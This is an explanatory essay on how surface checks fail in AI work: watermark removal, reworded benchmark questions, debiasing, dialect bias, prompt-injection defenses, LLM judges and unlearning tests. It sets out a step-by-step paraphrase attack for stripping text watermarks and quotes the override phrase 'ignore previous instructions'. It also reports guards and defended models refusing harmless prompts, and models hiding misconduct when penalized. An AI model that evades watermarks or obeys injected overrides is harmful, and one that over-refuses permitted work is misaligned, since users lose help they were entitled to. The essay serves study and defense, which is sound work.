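Hanlin Zhang, Barak and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand a determined attacker, whether it marks words or meaning. Their argument needs two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether one answer to a prompt is as good as another. The attacker must also be able to make random changes that often preserve quality and that, in sufficient number, can lead from any good answer to practically any other. The attack then goes like this:

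1. The attacker takes a marked answer and has another program rewrite a random part of it.
2. If the new version is at least as good, the attacker keeps it, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.
3. The attacker repeats this until the text is practically a random choice among all good answers and no longer depends on where it started.

A watermark with few false positives can mark only a small share of the possible good answers, since it would otherwise flag ones that people write. An attacker who repeatedly changes small parts of a marked answer, keeping only versions that are still good, will therefore probably end up with text that lacks the mark. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which scheme was used. A weaker model than the one that wrote the answer is enough, because judging an answer and changing small parts of it are easier than writing it. Zhang and colleagues used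 this attack to remove three text watermarks, including the green-list watermark, with little loss of quality.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but whether they hold is disputed. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada et al., 2025) found that texts still showed traces of their origin after hundreds of edits, so the walk through good answers is much slower than the argument requires. The automatic quality judges also made many mistakes. Attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but they both removed it and left text that people found acceptable only 10% of the time.

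These results count against the attacks tested, but better models should make both assumptions more realistic, because they judge quality more accurately and can change larger parts of a text without damaging it. In practice, it is easier for someone with access to a good unmarked model to have it rewrite the whole answer once. The impossibility argument matters most for semantic watermarks, because they are designed to survive such a rewrite. A patient attacker could still remove them by changing the points an essay makes, as long as the essay stays good. The argument matters less for a student who copies a chatbot's answer and changes a few words.

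### Watermarks under EU law

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). About 190 organizations had signed a more detailed EU code of practice by August. As ArentFox Schiff explains, the code requires marks only on generated text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The limit makes sense because the watermark signal is weak in short texts. US rules are less demanding. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, as CEPA, a policy institute, points out.

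Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit it to the EU. It hasn't published detection rates, but it expects some of the watermark to survive light editing and none to survive a complete rewrite, after which it says it is "arguable" whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrote the text, but text rewritten by another company's model is still AI-generated, even though Claude's watermark is gone.

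Anthropic lists as a limitation that proofreading alone may trigger the watermark, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Stan (2026) objected in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the law exempts text that Claude only corrects. Anthropic then clarified that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas will probably leave too little to detect, while heavier editing leaves more. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark even if a person wrote all of the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation.

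OpenAI followed on October 5 with textGrain, a text watermark. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex would start marking eligible text in the EU within weeks. Companies that use OpenAI's models through its API can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations".

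The company's figures support that description. At a target of 1% false positives, the detector caught about 80% of psychology passages with 200 tokens and 95% of those with 400. At 200 tokens, the shortest length the EU code covers, it therefore missed about one psychology passage in five before any editing. OpenAI says the rates for mathematics were substantially lower. 樊 reports that, in a separate test with 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

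This decline is roughly what the green-list arithmetic would predict if each token's mark depended on the token itself and the two or three before it. If the detector's scores are roughly normally distributed, detection rates of 92%, 66% and 17% correspond to average scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. The signal lost 27% of its strength after the first set of changes and 63% after the second. This calculation is rough because people don't choose words to replace at random and the strength of the signal varies between texts.

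OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that the company gave no figures for the comparison. Mistral's 91 to 95% looks even better, and at a stricter threshold, but finding out which watermark is stronger would require testing both on texts of the same kind and length, with the same edits.

### What a missing watermark shows

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. The text may be too short or too predictable to carry a detectable watermark, or somebody may have reworded it. It may also come from an older model, a model without a watermark, or one whose company uses a different key. Text from OpenAI's models may lack a watermark because the user was outside the EU or a business left the option off.

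Even if none of that applies, editing can make a negative result nearly useless. Suppose people wrote 100 texts of 400 tokens and ChatGPT wrote another 100 with its watermark on. If nobody edits them, the detector flags 92 of ChatGPT's texts and one of the human ones, so an unflagged text has only a 7% chance of being ChatGPT's. If users replace a quarter of the words in ChatGPT's texts with synonyms, the detector flags only 17 of them. An unflagged text then has a 46% chance of being ChatGPT's, hardly less than the 50% before the test. A flagged text still has a 94% chance, so a positive result remains informative even when the detector misses most watermarked texts.

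Few people can run such a test. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations, because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. In August Anthropic promised a detection service for programmers. In December Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was glad the law had passed but disappointed that the public still had no effective tools. Wider access would make evasion easier, since anyone who wants to hide a text's origin could keep editing until the detector no longer flags it.

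A positive result also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text in its current form. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The watermark can't show that the text still says what the model wrote, either. If someone changes "approved" to "rejected" in a watermarked article about a committee, nearly all of the watermark survives, and the detector will still attribute the article to the model even though it now reports the opposite.

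## The same pattern in benchmark cleaning, debiasing and safety training

Editing a finished text can get it past a detector or remove its watermark. Surface checks can also fail earlier, while developers are building a model. Developers search the training data for test questions, try to remove the model's bias and train it to reject attacks, and they need a way to measure whether each step worked.

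### Reworded test questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A model that has seen them in training can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so developers try to remove the questions from the training data. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI looked for runs of text that appeared in both the training data and the benchmarks, using runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

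To see what such searches miss, the researchers had a language model reword each test question, and try again if an overlap check still found a match. In one math problem, Janet's ducks now "produce" 16 eggs "each day" where they used to "lay" 16 "per day", and all the numbers stayed the same. The researchers then trained Llama 2 and CodeLlama models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals:

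| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school math) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time, so a much smaller model now appeared to program better. Even training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised the English score to 80.9%. But these models were trained on a reworded version of the whole test, 16 times over for MMLU. The experiment shows how much cheating an overlap check would allow, but gives little evidence of how much ordinary training data inflate scores.

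Yang and colleagues also compared methods for finding the reworded questions. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real matches) and recall (the share of real matches that the method flags). Searching for shared runs of ten words got an F1 of 0 on reworded questions from all three MMLU subjects they tried. This was almost guaranteed, since they had kept rewording until an overlap check found nothing. Embedding search scored 0.81 to 0.99 on English rewordings, but at most 0.18 on Chinese ones when it used an English embedding model.

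Their own tool, the LLM decontaminator, first uses embeddings to find the training items closest to each test question. GPT-4 then checks whether any of them rewords the question. The tool scored between 0.94 and 0.99 in both languages. It also avoided a false positive that overlap checks produce, where two unrelated algebra questions are flagged because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

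In real datasets, the tool found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a collection of exercises written by an OpenAI model. It also found rewordings of 79 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH, another benchmark, in that benchmark's own training set. One test question asks how many three-digit numbers are multiples of 11, and the matching training question asks how many are divisible by 11. These matches could have arisen without anyone deliberately rewording a test question. For example, one of the CodeAlpaca matches is an exercise in adding up the numbers from 1 to n, which most programming courses include.

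### What rewordings do to scores

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search of the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all the data from its later training stages and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text. They found at least one reworded duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces.

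Overlap checks would have removed very few of these duplicates. The best single method, GPT-4's 50-character rule, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, and all the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. However, the Olmo team had already cleaned its data, which presumably removed some of the easy cases. The definition of a duplicate is also broad, covering any training item that poses the same task or a more general one, or supplies the key idea. A model can learn a real skill from such an item, such as how to flatten a nested list from somebody else's code.

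The next question is whether duplicates raise scores only on the questions they duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR is a set of long reasoning puzzles. The HumanEval column shows how the models trained on MBPP duplicates did on that separate programming benchmark:

| Training | MuSR, duplicated half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
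|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | – | 46% | 55% |
| Exact copies | 88% | 87% | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| Reworded duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 55% | 54% | 67% |

The MuSR gains can't come from remembered answers, because they are just as large on puzzles that had no duplicate in the training data. Olmo 3 got better at this type of puzzle. It didn't improve on a second set of detective puzzles, but its scores there were close to chance before and after training, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show any progress. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used in training, so Olmo 3 may also have learned a stronger model's method.

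The MBPP results are the best counter-evidence. Training on exact copies mostly helped with the copied questions, and the HumanEval score, if anything, fell. Training on reworded duplicates helped with both halves of MBPP and raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, as one would expect if the model had learned some programming. The standard errors were three to four points, so the smaller differences could be chance. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewordings hardly helped, and one version lowered the score by nearly nine points. But that test was compromised because Olmo 3's training data already contained about half of the ZebraLogic questions word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

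A final experiment included duplicates at a rate meant to match real training data, with four duplicates of each duplicated question per 10,000 examples. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR questions than they did after clean training. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the cleanly trained model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of its training.

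The proportion of duplicates in the experiment is probably too high as well. If each of MBPP's roughly 420 questions had its own four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, those duplicates would make up 17% of the training data. More likely, one training item often duplicates several questions. The experiment gave every question separate duplicates, so MuSR puzzles made up 5% of its training examples.

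### Word vectors that pass a bias score

Before today's chatbots, many language programs relied on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. These vectors pick up stereotypes from the text they are trained on. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points along the direction from "she" to "he". For a vector v and a gender direction g of length 1, this is v · g. They removed the bias from words that should be neutral by replacing v with v − (v · g)g, which makes the score exactly zero.

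Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, pointed out that removing the gender component from neutral words' vectors hardly changes how similar those words are to one another. Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.6 and a component of −0.3 each along the gender direction. Removing that component lowers their similarity only to (0.6 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09), or about 0.56. "Nurse" is now no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and other jobs that people associate with women.

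One test sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without using the bias labels. The clusters matched the original gender bias for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. Another test trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it correctly predicted the former bias of 89% of 4,000 others. A second debiasing method, which tries to keep gender information in a single coordinate during training and then drops that coordinate, did no better on the classifier test, with the former bias predicted correctly for 97% of the words.

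The clusters partly reflect subject matter. The female-biased words include "bra" and "sew" and the male-biased ones "teammates" and "rookie", and a program could separate clothing from sport without any information about gender. The clusters could still do harm, because a program that screens résumés could use the same words to favor men. Gonen and Goldberg make this argument but didn't test such a program.

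Removing a direction can change behavior too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models make hiring decisions. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests, but once the researchers added realistic details, the instructions failed and the models favored Black over White candidates and women over men. The researchers found directions in the models' activations that correlate with race and gender and neutralized them while the models ran. This kept the bias below 2.5% in every scenario and mostly below 1%, with little loss of performance. They measured bias in the hiring decisions, which is much stronger evidence of changed behavior than a zero along the edited directions would be.

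### Kind words for a group, harsh ones for its dialect

A model may also infer somebody's race from the way they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speaker. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up" in African American English and "I am so happy when I wake up" in standard American English. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 12 models, including GPT-4, and their main set had 2,019 pairs of texts.

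When the prompt named African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with them were all positive, for example "brilliant". When only the dialect hinted at race, the top adjectives were all negative. The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been through training on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the top adjectives changed as follows:

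| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Group named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement is statistically significant in the first row but not in the second. Hofmann and colleagues are correct that human feedback makes the discrepancy worse, but only because the overt associations improved while the covert ones stayed about the same. They note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. The training may even teach it to favor standard English, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score outputs during such training, often give higher scores to text in that dialect.

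The dialect also affected decisions. The models judged hypothetical defendants based only on a text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of those who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of the African American English users and 22.8% of the others. Real courts don't try cases this way, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size in practice.

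### Dialect tests on newer models

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten open models on judgments about tenants, neighbors and roommates. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after a text in African American English than after the same message in standard American English, and 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin. The direction was fairly consistent, and speakers of African American English fared worse as potential roommates in all ten models.

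But the effects are small, only modestly larger than the differences the researchers got when they compared people who like red with people who like blue. Some also make little sense as stereotypes. For example, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely for roommates who write Nigerian Pidgin.

Abdullah and Orji see a link between negative adjectives and how unfamiliar a text is to the models. The two varieties with more negative adjectives were also the hardest for the models to predict, while standard Nigerian English was the easiest and got fewer negative adjectives than standard American English. The correlation is 0.92, but it rests on four data points. Hofmann's team had already found evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. Larger models were better at predicting African American English but more prejudiced against its speakers. A general reaction to noisy text or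 to other dialects, such as Appalachian English, could not explain the results either.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The gap in ratings between dialects was small to moderate on most traits when a model saw one tweet at a time, and generally larger when it saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap, measured as the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, grew by about half on average. A fairness test that scores applicants separately could therefore understate the bias of a system that ranks them.

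Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased the gap in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that models give kinder responses when race is explicit, but the two results are compatible. The earlier study named a group of people, while this one labeled tweets, and a model that avoids insulting African Americans may still rate a tweet labeled as dialect as less articulate.

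They also trained a Llama model directly on the measure of bias, teaching it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When the model saw one tweet at a time, as in training, the gap shrank for only about half of the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

### Word associations and reasoning

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, borrowed another test from psychology. GPT-4 did very well on standard bias benchmarks. On one of them, when a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or labels after each. The bias score is the sum of two shares minus 1, such as the share of "girl" labels placed after humanities words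 plus the share of "boy" labels placed after science words, minus 1. A score of 0 means equal treatment and 1 means a perfect stereotype. In one answer, GPT-4 placed five of seven "girl" labels after humanities words and five of seven "boy" labels after science words, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

Across eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared. In a typical answer about race, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. This result is ambiguous because the two words also name colors, and English has many phrases in which black stands for something bad. A second test avoids this ambiguity by having the model make decisions about people. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of two job candidates and was more likely to recommend the White candidate for an executive position and the Black one for a secretarial position. The bias in such decisions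 was weaker than in the word lists but still significant for 19 stereotypes.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with newer models and 15 of the stereotypes. They ran each model with and without reasoning, in which it works through a problem in writing before it answers:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
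|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the bias remained in all four model families. Reasoning removed about 70% of it for OpenAI and Anthropic and almost none for Google and Meta. The Anthropic figures come from one model with reasoning on and off, but the OpenAI figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that reduction.

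This looks like a real improvement, but a model with time to think may instead be recognizing a famous bias test and balancing its answers. The largest reductions were for well-known stereotypes, such as race and guilt or gender and careers, while scores for skin tone and body weight barely changed. Apsel and Jones didn't test decisions about people, which would help tell the two explanations apart.

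### Defenses against prompt attacks

In some experiments, penalizing visible signs of misconduct has taught models to hide it. Training against prompt injection has a different weakness, which mainly affects harmless requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" into text that a model will read, for example on a web page. Developers can train the model to resist these instructions, or they can add a prompt guard, a separate program that classifies inputs as safe or unsafe before the model reads them. They usually judge these defenses by how many known attacks they stop.

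Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested such defenses on harmless inputs instead. Injected instructions in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, so the researchers put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. They tested Llama 3 and Mistral with two kinds of defensive training, StruQ and SecAlign. On MMLU questions, the models failed to give a usable answer this often:

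| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama figures are weaker evidence than they look because the Llama prompt put the second question in a separate field labeled "input". StruQ teaches a model to follow instructions in one field and treat another as data, so a model that ignores a question in the second field may be doing what it was trained to do. The Mistral prompt had no such field, and Mistral still failed on most second questions with either defense. The paper is unclear about whether the undefended models also got two questions at once in this test. But in another test with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering,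 while Mistral with StruQ left many questions unanswered from the second one on.

Vocabulary matters too. *InjecGuard* (2024) had found that some prompt guards treat words like "ignore" as a sign of an attack, even in an innocent sentence. Li's team ran five guards on ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three such trigger words, and then took the trigger words out again. The guards wrongly rejected these shares:

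| Guard | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues attribute increases of 40 to 50 points to the trigger words, but they base this on the first two columns, which come from different sets of prompts. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, and they show the words accounting for 30 points in ProtectAIv2 and about 10 or fewer in the others. LakeraGuard still rejected almost half of the prompts without the trigger words, so something else about these prompts must have caused the rejections.

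Defensive training of the model itself had smaller effects on this test. Llama 3 with SecAlign wrongly flagged 15.9% of the prompts with trigger words and none of the ordinary ones, while undefended Llama 3 flagged 7.1% of the prompts with trigger words and 2.2% of the ordinary ones. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the prompts with trigger words, so this kind of training doesn't always make a model depend on them.

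The third claim is that defended models do worse on topics missing from their defensive training. Average accuracy on three exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. However, three of the four averages for defended models are the same as those from the prompts with two questions, where the unanswered second question pulls the average down. The evaluation also lacked a comparison with familiar topics. Scores on first questions, which separate the effects better, fell on MMLU from 68% to between 55% and 60% for Llama 3, and from 46% to about 30% for Mistral. So the training made the models less accurate, but the cause could be general damage from the extra training.

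Li's team suggests adding harmless examples that look like attacks to the training data, so that position and vocabulary no longer predict the right answer. The team hasn't tried this or tested reworded attacks. A defense that relies on these cues may well miss an attack that comes early in the prompt and avoids the usual words.

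## Checks that test the behavior instead of the wording

A string match takes almost no work and gives the same result every time. Checks that are harder to satisfy by rewording take more work, give less consistent results, or both. A tester can compare meanings, ask the same question in many ways, keep one metric out of training, or examine the model itself.

### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity is the easiest replacement for a string match, but it reflects a sentence's topic more than its claim. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase scored 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation 0.93 to 0.97. The negation scored higher in eight models and tied in the ninth. The problem was milder in a larger test,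 where the paraphrase scored higher than the negation 77% of the time among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants yields a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two versions raises the similarity to 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the harmless edit also accepts the reversal. Thresholds don't carry over between models either. With one family of embeddings in Cao's test, even pairs that people rated as unrelated scored between 0.6 and 1.

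An entailment model instead classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It should recognize that a rejected budget contradicts an approved one. The full committee sentence entails "The committee approved the budget", but not the other way around, so checking equivalence takes two tests. Entailment can also be too strict for finding leaks. If someone asks an unlearned model for the name of the author born in Kuwait City, it might reply that it can't discuss Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. That reply gives the name away without entailing that he is the author. Singh and colleagues have their LLM judge count such refusals as leaks.

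Comparing the meaning of two texts cannot show whether their similarity comes from copying or coincidence. Two reporters at the same committee meeting will write sentences with the same content, and an embedding, an entailment model and a judge will all rate them as equivalent. That is fine for a privacy test, but in a copyright test it would produce false accusations. The tester therefore needs to know how high independently written texts on the same subject score, much as extraction tests need passages from outside the training data.

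### How far to trust an LLM judge

Judges do best when they have a correct answer to compare with. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that, with one, even a model with 4 billion parameters graded nearly as well as people. In *SanSi* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 regraded 500 answers under a reworded instruction and gave 97.4% of them the same label as before. Singh and colleagues replaced their judge with a newer model, which changed the scores by at most one percentage point. In their human check, the six evaluators saw the judge's verdict before deciding whether it was right, which made the check less strict than it could have been.

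Judges are much less accurate on hard material when they have no correct answer to compare against. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) covers tasks in which an AI agent has to call software tools in the right order. On the hard tasks, judges without the correct solution agreed with the reference verdicts 77 to 82% of the time, regardless of how capable they were. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had to find the step where a piece of reasoning went wrong, and succeeded 61% and 59% of the time, respectively. Rewording the faulty step changed these figures by at most 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

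A judge can be insensitive to wording and still be wrong four times in ten. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how often a judge keeps its verdict when the instruction is reworded, so a judge that makes the same mistake both times gets a perfect score.

In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 LLM judges in March and April of that year. Accuracy at picking the objectively better of two answers ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at predicting human preferences but twentieth on objective correctness, so a tester has to validate a judge on the kind of question it will grade. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, but it favored one position over the other by about 62 to 38. Singh and colleagues use this model as their judge, so position bias could affect their comparisons of answer quality,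 though not their yes-or-no test for leaks, which doesn't involve choosing between two answers.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance. They prefer Cohen's κ, which is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. On human preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a κ of only 0.51. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole gap, since 84.9% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a κ of 0.70. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, while κ apparently includes them.

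Small changes to the graded text can also mislead judges. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) reworded and reformatted answers without changing their content and found that none of four judges was reliable on every benchmark. Extra spaces and blank lines often did more damage than paraphrasing. In the worst paraphrase result, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of student essays on a six-point scale, though some of the misses may be ordinary disagreements about grades. Claude Opus 4.5 instead missed changes that mattered, catching only 11 of 16 records of AI agents at work that the researchers had edited to break the rules.

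Using several models as judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies. Six such judges provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five weaker open models raised that to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

### Worst-case scoring

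A model may reveal a fact when a question is phrased one way but not another, and even a perfect judge grades only the answers it receives. Testers therefore ask each question in several ways. The average score is the share of all answers that leak a fact, while the worst-case score is the share of facts that leak in at least one answer.

If each of ten phrasings has a 10% chance of producing a leak and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who tries all ten phrasings will probably get a leak, which the 10% average doesn't show.

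Real phrasings are not independent, because they share key terms and all depend on whether the model still has the fact. Suppose 100 facts are each tested with ten phrasings, and 10% of the answers leak. Ten facts could leak under every phrasing while the rest never do, for a worst-case score of 10%, or every fact might leak under exactly one of its ten phrasings, for a score of 100%. The average is the same in both cases, so the tester has to count the facts that leak under at least one phrasing.

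Singh and colleagues' results show how much the tests can overlap. In one experiment, a model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles internal activations, revealed 14% of the facts under at least one of 15 paraphrases. With other questions and answers placed before the paraphrases, it revealed 16%. If these two tests were independent, together they would have revealed 28% of the facts, but they revealed 19%. Adding fill-in-the-blank sentences and hints revealed no more facts for RMU, and only one more in a hundred for NPO.

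Even 15 paraphrases can miss things. Three small language models wrote all of them from the same instruction, so they probably resemble one another more than real users' questions do. They were also all in English, and unlearning often fails to carry over to other languages. One new kind of question may therefore reveal more than another dozen paraphrases of the same kind.

### What happened to the rankings

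Singh and colleagues rescored six unlearning methods on questions about famous people, replacing ROUGE with a judge and a single phrasing with the worst case over nine paraphrases, with and without other questions in front. For four of the methods they also report the judge's score on the original phrasing alone, which helps separate the two changes. All figures are percentages, and lower means less leakage:

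| Method | ROUGE | Judge, original question | Judge, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| JensUn | 1.8 | – | 6.1 |
| DPO | 19.6 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 22.3 | 24.4 | 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 40.5 | 68.7 |
| Refusal training | 46.3 | – | 74.8 |

The methods' ranking hardly changed. JensUn and gradient difference swapped first and second place, and on a set of fill-in-the-blank questions the only change was that DPO and NPO were no longer tied. But the gaps between scores changed a lot. Gradient difference and JensUn looked equally good by ROUGE, but in the worst case gradient difference leaked more than three times as much as JensUn. Most of the increase in measured leakage came from the additional phrasings. The judge found no leaks from gradient difference on the original questions, so a better grader alone would not have revealed the problem.

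*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) tested unlearning on TOFU, the questions about invented authors, using both the original wording and paraphrases by a GPT model. A judge checked whether each answer entailed the correct one. The paper's own method leaked almost nothing with either wording. Paraphrasing raised leakage from 8.3% to 36.7% for PDU, which limits how much unlearning may damage other knowledge, and from 36% to 49% for BLUR, which gives priority to forgetting.

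These increases understate the failure, because the paraphrased questions were harder. Before unlearning, the model answered 82.5% of the original questions but only 50% of the paraphrased ones. After PDU, it kept 10% of that accuracy on the original wording and 73% on the paraphrases. After BLUR, it kept 44% and 98%.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, have since adopted the combination of paraphrases, a judge and worst-case scoring for their own unlearning method. This combination requires many model calls, since fifteen paraphrases, each asked with and without other questions in front, need 30 answers and 30 verdicts per fact. Singh and colleagues left hints and blanks out of their standard test partly to reduce the number of calls to the judge.

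Worst-case scoring also increases the effect of judging errors and lucky guesses. If a judge wrongly reports a leak in 1% of answers, a fact with 30 harmless answers has a 26% chance of counting as leaked. A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 15 attempts, which is why Singh and colleagues wrote questions whose answers are specific names, dates and places. If a retain-only model exists, a tester can give it the same phrasings to see how many apparent leaks come from guesses and judging errors.

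### Keeping a metric out of training

Once developers train a model against paraphrased questions and a judge, the model can adapt to them as it would to exact match. Developers can compare the metric they optimize with a held-out metric, which plays no part in training.

Machine translation has the clearest measurements. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, had a model produce 20 candidate translations of each sentence and chose the one that a given metric rated as most similar to the others. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics trained to predict human ratings, while BLEU counts shared wording. From English to Chinese, the scores were:

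| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 |

Choosing translations with a neural metric raised that metric's score and lowered the other two. A widening gap like this shows that optimization is increasing something that one metric rewards and the other doesn't, but it doesn't show which metric is right. BLEU also falls when a good translation uses different words from the reference, so the four-point drop could be harmless. The drop in BLEURT is more worrying, but it is small and didn't occur in the other language pairs. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared COMET with human ratings and found that COMET scores overstated the improvements.

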